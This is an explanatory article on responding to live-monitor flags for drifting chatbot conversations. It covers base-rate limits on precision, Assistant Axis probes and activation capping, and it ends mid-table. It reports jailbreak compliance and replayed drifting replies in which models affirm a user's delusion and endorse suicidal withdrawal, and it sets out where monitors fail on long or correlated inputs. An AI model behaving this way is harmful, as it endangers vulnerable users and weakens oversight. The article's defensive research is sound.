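# What to do when a live monitor flags a drifting chatbot conversation

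## Drift, live monitors and the six possible responses

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model that its developer has trained to play a character that is helpful, careful and open about being software. Over a long conversation, the assistant sometimes drifts, which means its behaviour gradually moves away from what the developer intended. For example, an assistant that began by urging a lonely person to phone a friend may agree fifty messages later that friends are overrated. A live monitor is a second system that scores the conversation as it happens and flags it when the score crosses a set threshold.

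A flag doesn't affect the user until a person or an automated system acts on it. Which action makes sense depends on what the monitor measured and how the conversation went wrong.

### How a conversation drifts without an attacker

Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the chat model the whole conversation so far, including the new message, because the model retains nothing between turns. The model processes all of this text to produce its next reply. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that earlier turns stay in the input in full, so the input grows with every turn, although chat products may drop the oldest messages when space runs out. The full input is called the context, and it usually opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see.

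The model turns each word or piece of a word in the context into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network then updates. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. The model produces the next word from the activations, so the manner of the reply comes from them too.

Because the model rereads its context, it can drift even when the user means no harm. The system prompt is most of what the model reads at the start of a chat, but only a small fraction after two hours. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews 2024 experiments in which Li and colleagues saw models depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li's team suspected that the growing conversation outweighs the prompt. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes, the experiments used LLaMA-2-70B in conversation with itself, so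 the eight-round figure is weak evidence of how quickly a current assistant would drift with a human user, though the suspected mechanism is still plausible.

The other cause is the model's own past replies, which sit in the context alongside the user's words. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models lean on them too heavily, so that errors and habits of style in one reply carry into the next, and uses the term context pollution for this. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the claim as an inequality. Write $U$ for the user's messages so far and $A$ for the assistant's earlier replies; then, on average,

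$$p(\text{correct} \mid U, A) < p(\text{correct} \mid U).$$

The model does better on tasks with a right answer when its earlier replies are removed from the context. Otherwise, an early misreading of the request can linger after the user has cleared it up. Character probably works in a similar way, in that one slightly gushing reply serves on the next turn as an example of how the assistant talks.

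The resulting curve varies between conversations. Across the 810 simulated mental-health conversations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), scores for concerning chatbot behaviour rose on average with the turn number, but individual conversations followed four patterns. Some stayed safe, some worsened step by step, some went bad straight after the first turn and stayed bad, and some recovered. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports drift in 160 of 449 sessions with a care assistant for older adults. Drift was rare at the start of a session and most common in the later middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth of the session to 38% at the peak. Episodes lasted only about two turns on average, so a monitor that flags every one will often flag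 drift that is about to end.

Newer models do better but still show the pattern. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write new assistant replies for 229 real ChatGPT conversations that had started without problems and gone wrong later. The best model, xAI's Grok-4.7 from September 2026, broke at least one rule (against flattery, faked feelings and the like) in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of single opening messages. Part of that gap exists because a conversation contains several replies, each of which could break a rule.

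The case for monitoring conversations live, as well as testing models before release, rests heavily on an admission by OpenAI, the largest provider. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI said that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

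OpenAI has worked on the problem since. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen for being hard. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported a 50% improvement in safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't give the starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how many failures remain. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI, Anthropic has publicly described the same difficulty. The primer also found that all the big developers it looked at have filters that trigger on a single message. These filters are unsuited to conversations in which no single message looks alarming.

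### Two things a flag can mean

A flag may indicate that the model is behaving abnormally or that the user is in danger. People confuse the two, partly because the worst cases involve both, but either can occur alone.

Suppose a user writes that they want to die, and the assistant replies warmly, takes it seriously and gives a helpline number. Nothing is wrong with the model, so a response that repairs the model would not help. Suppose instead that a coding assistant, after hours of debugging, says it deeply loves Python, when a fresh copy would have explained that it has no preferences. The assistant has drifted, though mildly and perhaps harmlessly, and there is no reason to show the programmer a suicide hotline.

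OpenAI estimates signs of risk in users separately from failures in the model's replies. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that replies falling short of its policy in this area had dropped by 65%. Eliminating those replies could still leave the share of users showing these signs unchanged.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built a monitor at Microsoft around this distinction. It checks only the model's replies, for eight behaviours. Four are claims by the model to be conscious, to have emotions, to have a body or to have a human past. The other four are playing on the user's attachment, offering itself as a replacement for human company, promising to agree no matter what, and helping to invade someone else's privacy. Whether any of this hurts a given user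 depends on the user's life, about which the monitor has no information. The Microsoft team therefore warns that a detection is not evidence that anybody was harmed and should not be used to judge a particular user or conversation. This makes it harder to justify an automatic response to a single detection. Repeated detections carry more weight. In conversations from people with delusion-linked chats, a behaviour that had just appeared was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear again in the next reply.

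Danger to the user can also build up slowly. OpenAI points out that an ordinary-looking question may read very differently next to something the same person wrote an hour earlier. The model's manner can stay steady while this happens, and a monitor for drift would then miss the danger.

### Reading the text or reading the activations

Monitors come in two kinds. The first, text classifiers, use only the text of the conversation. The simpler ones convert a message into numbers with an off-the-shelf tool and feed those to a small statistical model. Others use a second language model to assess the message, which takes more computation. Akpinar and colleagues combined the two, so that the simpler classifier screens every reply and the language model checks only the suspicious ones. On replies that a person had labelled, the combined system had an average precision of 0.86 across the eight behaviours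 (86% of its flags were correct) and an average recall of 0.76 (it caught 76% of the replies that showed the behaviour). On a sample of ordinary chats, it cut calls to the language model by 97%. Text classifiers don't need access to the chatbot's internals, so a company can use one on a chatbot it rents from another company.

Activation monitors, or probes, skip the words and use the numbers the model has computed anyway. In the simplest design the score is

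$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ holds the activations at the $j$-th of $n$ words and $w$ is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. The attraction is the price. Checking every conversation with a second model of similar size could double the running cost, whereas Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found probes that matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of them, on to a language model lowered the error further. Google DeepMind has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

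Those probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the user's messages, not the model's replies, so they do not measure drift. They also had the most trouble with long inputs, and a drift monitor would have to work on long conversations. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Some averaged over thousands of words, which diluted a signal found in only a few of them, while other designs raised too many false alarms. Using the highest score in the text instead of the average helped, but detection in long conversations with many turns remained only partly solved.

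### The Assistant Axis as a monitor

The most fully worked-out activation monitor for drift is the Assistant Axis. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) builds it for three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers started with 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts telling the model to play it and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They used a language model to filter out replies that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector, a long list of numbers, for each role. They got the default assistant's vector from another 1,200 replies, given under neutral system prompts or none.

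The axis is then a subtraction:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}},$$

the assistant's average minus the average over the roles that the model fully played. To score a new reply, one averages its activations into a vector $h$ and takes the product $\langle h, v\rangle$. A high value means the model is close to its default character and a low value means it has moved towards the jesters and ghosts.

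Another result from Lu and colleagues partly addresses the concern that the subtraction would produce a direction like this for any model. They also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most from one another, without singling out the assistant. It was close to the axis in all three models (a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean identical), and the default assistant was near one end.

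They then tracked the score through conversations. A stronger language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. The models stayed in the assistant range in the coding and writing conversations but moved steadily away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This drift appeared in all three models and with each of three different simulated users. The simulated users were not trying to jailbreak the models, that is, trick them into breaking their rules.

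The good result for coding may not hold in longer sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused a real coding session of 1,242 turns at 12 points and asked the model a few personal questions on the side, such as its favourite programming language. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. The shift was often there at the first point measured and did not keep growing. Ding and colleagues scored text rather than activations, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but it would be too strong to conclude from the first that coding is safe.

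Using only the user's latest message, Lu and colleagues could explain between 53% and 77% of the variation in the score of each reply, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. So the score depends mainly on the latest message and little on earlier scores. It is low when users disclose painful feelings, press the model about its inner life, or ask for writing in a particular voice. In one test, a series of plain how-to questions brought a model back from the role of an insider-trading broker. An axis monitor therefore reacts to the topic of a conversation as well as to real problems, and would probably flag many conversations in which someone is only sad or curious.

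A low score is a useful but far from decisive predictor of harmful replies. The researchers put a model into one of the 275 roles on the first turn and made a harmful request on the second. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Distance misses some important differences between roles. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complies far more readily. The first turns were also deliberate role-play, so the results apply to slow drift only by extension. Replies near the assistant end almost never led to harmful ones, so a high score is stronger evidence of safety than a low score is of harm.

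A company considering the axis for a live product has two reasons for caution. First, the three models tested are well behind the frontier, none had reasoning training, and the users were simulated. Second, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared nine languages and found that a model's ordinary score is higher in languages with plentiful training data, so a threshold set on English chats would likely raise more false alarms in languages with less. Anthropic, where several of the axis researchers work, helped put a demonstration online that shows visitors the score while they chat. Lu and colleagues present its use in live products as a direction for later work.

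### The six responses

Once a flag is up, a provider can intervene at six different places.

- Steering changes the model's internals, by pushing its activations back towards the assistant character as it writes (activation capping does this only when they leave a set range).
- Correcting or resetting the context changes what the model reads before its next reply: the system adds a reminder, or removes, shortens or rewrites the earlier conversation.
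- Routing swaps the model itself, as in the plan of OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.
- Crisis resources alter what the user sees, for example through the banner that, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe, appears in Claude when a classifier picks up signs of suicide or self-harm.
- Ending the conversation takes away the user's access to that chat.
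- Escalation to human review changes who is watching, since trained staff read the conversation and decide what happens next, which under OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) can include alerting a friend or relative whom the user has named in advance.

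## False alarms and how sure a monitor must be before acting

All six responses have a downside when the flag is wrong. If the monitor is looking for people in danger, mistaken flags will probably outnumber correct ones, even if the monitor is very good. These cases are so rare that a tiny error rate on harmless conversations produces more flags than the real cases do.

### Rare events make most flags wrong

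In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can shift the figures a lot. In a footnote, it says it has to "tolerate some false positives" to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

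An example with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is truly concerning, and a monitor catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, 100 are concerning and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. So 99 flags out of roughly 1,100 are right, a precision of about 9%. In general, if $p$ is the base rate (the share of messages that are truly concerning), $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless messages flagged), then

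$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Raising recall from 99% to 100% would barely change the result. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would lift precision to about 50%.

Real monitors tend to have higher false-alarm rates than this. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Slingshot AI, tested an automated judge on the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's decisions, and found suicidal or self-harm content in 6. The judge had flagged all 6, plus 5 of the other 594, so its precision was 55%. Six cases are too few to estimate its recall reliably. On a general assistant where 1 conversation in 10,000 was concerning, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1%. The 86% precision of Microsoft's text classifier carries over to live chats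 only if the behaviours it looks for are as common there as in the labelled replies.

Activation probes have the same problem. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes on datasets in which half the examples were high-stakes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. If only 1 in 10,000 interactions were high-stakes, about 1 in 230 of the best probe's flags would be correct. McKenzie's team concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models they tried could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

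Drift in the model is much more common than danger to the user. At the care assistant's base rate, more than a third of sessions, the illustrative monitor's alarms would almost always be right. But it is hard to establish what normal behavior looks like. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested drift detectors set to raise an alarm on at most 5% of undisturbed streams. In one test, the best configuration caught only 6.7% of the real changes. In another, on dialogues, one measure mostly couldn't meet the 5% limit, and the others caught at most 11% of drifts within 33 turns. The undisturbed dialogues were also getting worse from the first turn, so the detectors had no stable baseline.

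### When a flag is strong enough to act on

A precision of 9% may be plenty for one response and hopeless for another. Let $q$ be the probability that a flag is right, $B$ the benefit of responding to a correct flag, and $C$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. Compared with doing nothing, responding is worth $qB - (1-q)C$ on average. This is above zero when

$$q > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a helpline link does 20 units of good for someone in danger and 1 unit of harm, through annoyance, to someone who isn't. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so a flag with a 9% chance of being right justifies the link. Now suppose a call to the police does 300 units of good for someone in danger, but 100 units of harm to someone who isn't, who gets a frightening visit and learns that a private conversation was shared outside the app. The threshold is 100/400, or 25%.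 At 9%, each call does 64 units of net harm on average, even though a correct call does fifteen times as much good as a correct link.

Whether a flag counts as correct also depends on the response it triggers. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a trial of a mental-health chatbot in which an alert only prompted a clinician to contact and assess the person. Most alerts came from a questionnaire, and the rest came from a language model that read finished chats. Of 71 completed assessments in the second phase, 30 were negative, 40 found suicidal thoughts or a past attempt without acute danger, and 1 found acute danger. The alerts were therefore correct 58% of the time if the response was to offer support, but about 1% of the time if it was to send urgent help. Clinicians reached fewer than half of the people with alerts,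 so the true figures could differ. Predicting deaths is harder still. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a review by Belsher and colleagues of 17 machine-learning models. Most of the models separated higher-risk from lower-risk people well, but for most of them, no more than 1 in 100 predictions of a suicide death was correct.

A life is arguably worth far more than 300 units. At 10,000 units, the police threshold falls to 1%, which would mean calling the police on very weak flags. But $B$ should be the gain over the next gentler response, such as a clinician's phone call, which would already have helped some of the same people. $C$ should also include harm to users whom the monitor never flags, because people who know that a chat can bring the police may stop confiding in it. Glasner and colleagues suspect that some participants held back suicidal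 thoughts because the app had told them a clinician might get in touch. These corrections probably keep the bar for police well above the bar for a link, but setting it exactly requires a value judgement that can't be derived from the formula.

Kramár and colleagues published the weights they used to set thresholds for their Gemini probes. They counted a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a percentage point of missed attacks. Because harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss can still count for far more than a single false alarm under these weights. If 1 message in 10,000 were an attack (an assumed figure), one miss would count about 1,000 times as much. By the rule above, that means acting on flags with as little as a 0.1% chance of being right, which makes sense only if the action is very mild or just a closer look.

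### Adding a slower second check

A second check runs only on what the first one flags, so it can afford to be slower and more expensive. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the resulting precision as

$$\frac{\Omega\,\Lambda_1\Lambda_2}{1+\Omega\,\Lambda_1\Lambda_2},$$

where $\Omega$ is the odds that a message is concerning before any check, and each $\Lambda$ is a check's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. Suppose the illustrative monitor passes its flags to a second check that keeps 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. About 94 real cases and 50 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 9% to 65%. The price is some delay and five more missed cases.

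The formula assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If the second check repeats the first one's mistake on half of the false alarms, about 525 false alarms remain and precision reaches only 15%. *Agentic Security* warns that shared mistakes are likely when both checks use the same model with different prompts, in which case the second check may add little besides delay.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check that Anthropic has tested. It looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not for drift or distress. A probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In December 2025, it ran as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without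 acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Refusing everything the probe sent on would have meant about 110 times as many refusals. The flags include correct ones as well as false alarms, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly flagged, but the precision is unknown.

The pairing worked partly because the two stages picked up different signals. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier gave better protection than combining two text classifiers. This is a reason to try the same pairing for drift, with an activation monitor such as the Assistant Axis as the first stage and a text classifier as the second.

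A slower check doesn't always raise fewer false alarms, though. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and 11.5% of harmless conversations written to look as if they might be building up to an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, wrongly flagged fewer of the ordinary prompts (0.3%) but more of the security questions (14.1%) and the conversations (19.7%). Harmless messages that look like attacks, as in those last two groups, are the kind a first stage passes on to a slower check.

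Adding more judges also helps less than the number of votes suggests. When $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

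### Repeated flags in one conversation

Repeated flags from one conversation are weaker evidence than the same number of independent flags. They share a topic, a user and often much of the same text, so whatever caused the first mistake is usually still there for the next. For example, a novelist drafting a suicide scene could set off a flag with every message. Three independent flags from the illustrative monitor would make danger almost certain, but with an error correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), ten flags would provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

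Averaging or repeating scores helps against random variation. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that a single odd token would be less likely to trigger a flag. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each conversation. In September 2025, one positive run was enough to flag a conversation, and 576 of 10,000 were flagged. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the team required three positive runs out of four for the December batch. That rule would have reduced September's flags to 258. Among the 318 conversations it would have dropped, clinicians found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources.

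A rule that required three flagged turns before the monitor acted would miss many of the care assistant's short drift episodes, and a person in danger may need help sooner.

Long conversations also give a monitor more chances to be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, a harmless chat of 100 messages has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Correlated errors would concentrate the false alarms in fewer chats. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), a paper on clinical monitoring, recommends using simulation to set a threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm within a moving window of time. In its simulations, standard methods were either too strict or allowed too many false alarms.

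The simulated or recorded data must also resemble the live product. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector for risk that builds up over several turns. When its threshold was set on a different dataset, the detector flagged all 120 harmless chats in a sample. Later versions, tested on about 1,000 harmless chats, had false-alarm rates between 0% and 20%. Even a monitor that ranks cases well can do damage when its flags trigger interventions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which interventions by a critic model with a ranking score of 0.94 out of 1 could make an AI agent less successful.

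### Clinicians disagree about which flags are right

Measuring precision and recall requires someone to judge which flags were correct, and in mental health that is usually a clinician. When psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 model replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A monitor that perfectly copied one clinician's judgement would therefore seem wrong about a quarter of the time if another clinician checked it.

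In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and human experts agreed in 78% to 87% of cases on whether counselling replies were harmful, but some of that agreement was due to chance. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.33 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor, and suicide and self-harm were among the topics they disagreed on most. Adding more raters wouldn't fix this, because the psychiatrists held different views of what a chatbot should do. One gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI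 and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5.

Clinicians agree more when the questions are narrower. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, gave clinicians a 30-item form about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' chance-corrected agreement on 90 simulated conversations was 0.77, and a language model using the same form matched their consensus at 0.81. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and had trained together on the form. A monitor validated this way reliably detects departures from the form, but Jafari's three psychiatrists might well disagree about what the form should contain.

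Clinicians seem to agree more about what a user has written than about how good the reply was, so flags for danger to the user are easier to validate than flags for a bad reply. Reviewers of the Ash conversations labeled whether each chat contained suicidal or self-harm content and whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources, and their labels matched in 332 of 343 cases. The 11 disagreements are about 3% of the cases, thirty times the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the worked example. Reviewers would probably disagree less on ordinary chats than on these, which the judge had already picked out as suspicious, but confirming a rate that low would take far more consistent labels than any of these panels produced.

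## Steering the model's activations back

Steering changes some of the numbers inside the model while it writes its next reply, to bring that reply closer to the behavior the developer trained. Users are less likely to notice this than any other response, because the conversation stays as it is, the same model answers and no banner appears. Steering makes sense only when the flag is about the model's behavior, not when the assistant is behaving normally and the user is in danger.

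The best-developed steering method for drift is activation capping. Lu and colleagues built it on the Assistant Axis, the direction in a model's activations that separates its default character from the roles it can play.

### How activation capping works

For every token, at a chosen layer, capping applies the update

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations the layer produces for that token, $v$ is the Assistant Axis at that layer, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the token's score along the axis, and $\tau$ is the cap, the lowest score allowed.

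Suppose $v$ has length 1, the score is −2 and the cap is 1. The score minus the cap is −3, so the minimum is −3 and the update adds $3v$ to the activations. This raises the score to −2 + 3 = 1, which is the cap. If the score were 4, the difference would be 3, the minimum would be 0, and the activations would not change. The vector $v$ needs length 1 because the new score is $\langle h,v\rangle + (\tau - \langle h,v\rangle)\lVert v\rVert^2$, which equals $\tau$ only when $\lVert v\rVert = 1$.

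The name is a little confusing, because this "cap" is a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies the method to stop models from gaming their tasks, calls a minimum a "floor" and a maximum a "cap".

The update doesn't change the part of $h$ perpendicular to the axis, which is most of $h$. On ordinary chats, all the main directions that distinguish roles together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the axis is a single direction. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably holds the content and grammar of the reply, which would explain how a model can change character and still do arithmetic correctly.

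### Choosing the cap and the layers

To set the cap, the researchers scored 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and the rest from the model playing other characters. They tried capping at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these scores. A higher cap changes more tokens, which should stop more harmful replies but is more likely to damage ordinary ones. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off.

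The cap is also close to the default assistant's average score, so it affects normal chats too. If the assistant's scores are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the cap and get a push, usually a small one.

Capping a single layer did too little, so Lu's team capped several neighbouring layers at once, each along its own axis. The best block was layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping along the direction in which the roles differ most from one another prevented fewer harmful replies than capping along these axes.

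### Results on jailbreaks and benchmarks

The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that tell the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request and then make the request. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, so roughly 26% to 35% would still have worked. That is well above the 0.5% to 4.5% rate of harmful replies when the models were asked the same kinds of question without a jailbreak.

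Capping barely lowered scores on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu's team included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's soft skills. Some settings raised scores slightly. The team seems to have picked the best setting using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks that it then reported, so the headline result is probably a bit too favorable.

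Jailbreaks differ from drift, though, because a jailbreak arrives all at once in the prompt and its sender wants the model to misbehave. The 60% figure shows that the axis affects behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many drifting conversations capping would correct.

### The replayed conversations

The evidence on drift itself comes from three conversations. In each, a person or a language model played a user whose messages might lead a model astray. Lu and colleagues then replayed the user's messages to a capped copy of the same model.

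In the first, a user talked with Qwen about whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user kept pushing, Qwen's score kept falling. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality", and later called the user a pioneer. The capped model discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way, didn't reinforce the delusion and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

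In the second, a user told Qwen about a trauma and began to withdraw from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever, encouraged a plan to go off-grid and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With capping, Qwen still offered comfort but pointed the user towards other people.

In the third conversation, a user who had grown attached to Llama spoke of leaving the world behind. Without capping, Llama's reply endorsed the idea. With capping, its reply treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress and gently suggested contact with others.

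These improvements are large and of the right kind, but three conversations are too few to give a success rate. The replay also reused the user's later messages, which were written in reply to the drifting model, so in the capped version the user answers things the assistant never said. Lu's team found that this did not badly disrupt the flow, but the replay can't show how a user would have reacted to the better replies. A real person might have calmed down, or might have pushed harder against a less agreeable assistant.

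The most important missing experiment for a provider that wants to respond to flags is whether switching the cap on after a model has drifted brings it back. Lu and colleagues did not test this. They capped activations on every token from the first turn, so the capped models never drifted. A live monitor flags a conversation after the model has drifted, when the context already contains a dozen replies in the wrong character.

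### Fixed and selective steering

Capping is one of several ways to push activations along a direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared three others on Llama 3.3 70B and the newer Qwen3.6-27B. They used a hidden system prompt to make the models dismissive or dishonest, then tried to steer them back to compassion or honesty.

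Fixed steering adds the same push to every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The two selective methods first check the token's score $\rho$ against a boundary $m$, which a simple classifier has learned from examples of good and bad replies. If $\rho \ge m$, they do nothing. If $\rho < m$, steering to a target moves the score to a set value $s$ on the good side,

$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v,$$

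and mirror steering reflects it across the boundary,

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. The target is $s = \mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+$, the average score of the good replies plus $\alpha$ times their standard deviation.

If the boundary is 1 and a token is at −2, mirror steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves the token to 4, as far above the boundary as it was below. A token at 0.9 moves only to 1.1. Steering to a target of 5 instead moves both tokens to 5, so the token that was just below the boundary moves by 4.1.

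With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the mirror formula becomes activation capping, with $m$ in place of $\tau$. For compassion, Herbster's team used $\alpha = 3$, which makes the push six times as strong, but they applied it at one layer, whereas Lu used 8 or 16.

The test closest to a troubled chat had 40 conversations of ten turns each. An unsteered copy of the model played an emotionally overwhelmed person looking for support, while the assistant had the dismissive system prompt and one of the three kinds of steering. All three kinds restored compassion and maintained it for all ten turns. Replies grew less coherent over the conversation under fixed steering, but did not under either selective method.

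The methods also differed in how much repetition they produced. Herbster and colleagues measured the share of four-token sequences (roughly four words) that occurred more than once within a reply. On Llama, fixed steering raised this share from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. Steering to a target raised it modestly, and mirror steering left it stable. Fixed steering also reused the most sentences from earlier turns, and mirror steering the fewest. All long conversations involve some repetition, but a distressed person who keeps getting the same consoling phrases may well conclude that nobody is listening.

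Fixed steering also made the model worse at unrelated tasks. Unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Steering towards compassion lowered the score by about 7 points with the fixed method and 4 with the target method, and barely changed it with the mirror method. Fixed steering did more damage in another experiment, on toxic replies. At the strength that best removed the insults, judges preferred the steered model's ordinary answers to the unsteered model's only about 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

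Selective steering, however, depends on a well-placed boundary. When the target method steered Llama towards honesty, the model's MMLU score fell to 65.8%, because neutral text such as exam questions scored around or below the honesty boundary and the method kept correcting it unnecessarily. The same method lowered Qwen's score by less than a point.

Herbster's experiment has the same timing problem as Lu's, because the steering and the instruction that caused the bad behaviour were both present from the start. It shows that steering can hold against constant pressure for ten turns, but not that it can bring back a model that has already drifted.

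### Steering over twenty turns

Ten turns is short for a conversation where drift is a concern. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports that several steering methods did badly in twenty-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B.

Each method was meant to make the model include a given concept, such as islands or mathematical operations, in every reply. Each was tested in 30 conversations across five concepts, and a language model judged whether each reply included the concept and was at least passably fluent. The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three.

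| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenos and colleagues' new method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT (shifts the whole distribution of activations) | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
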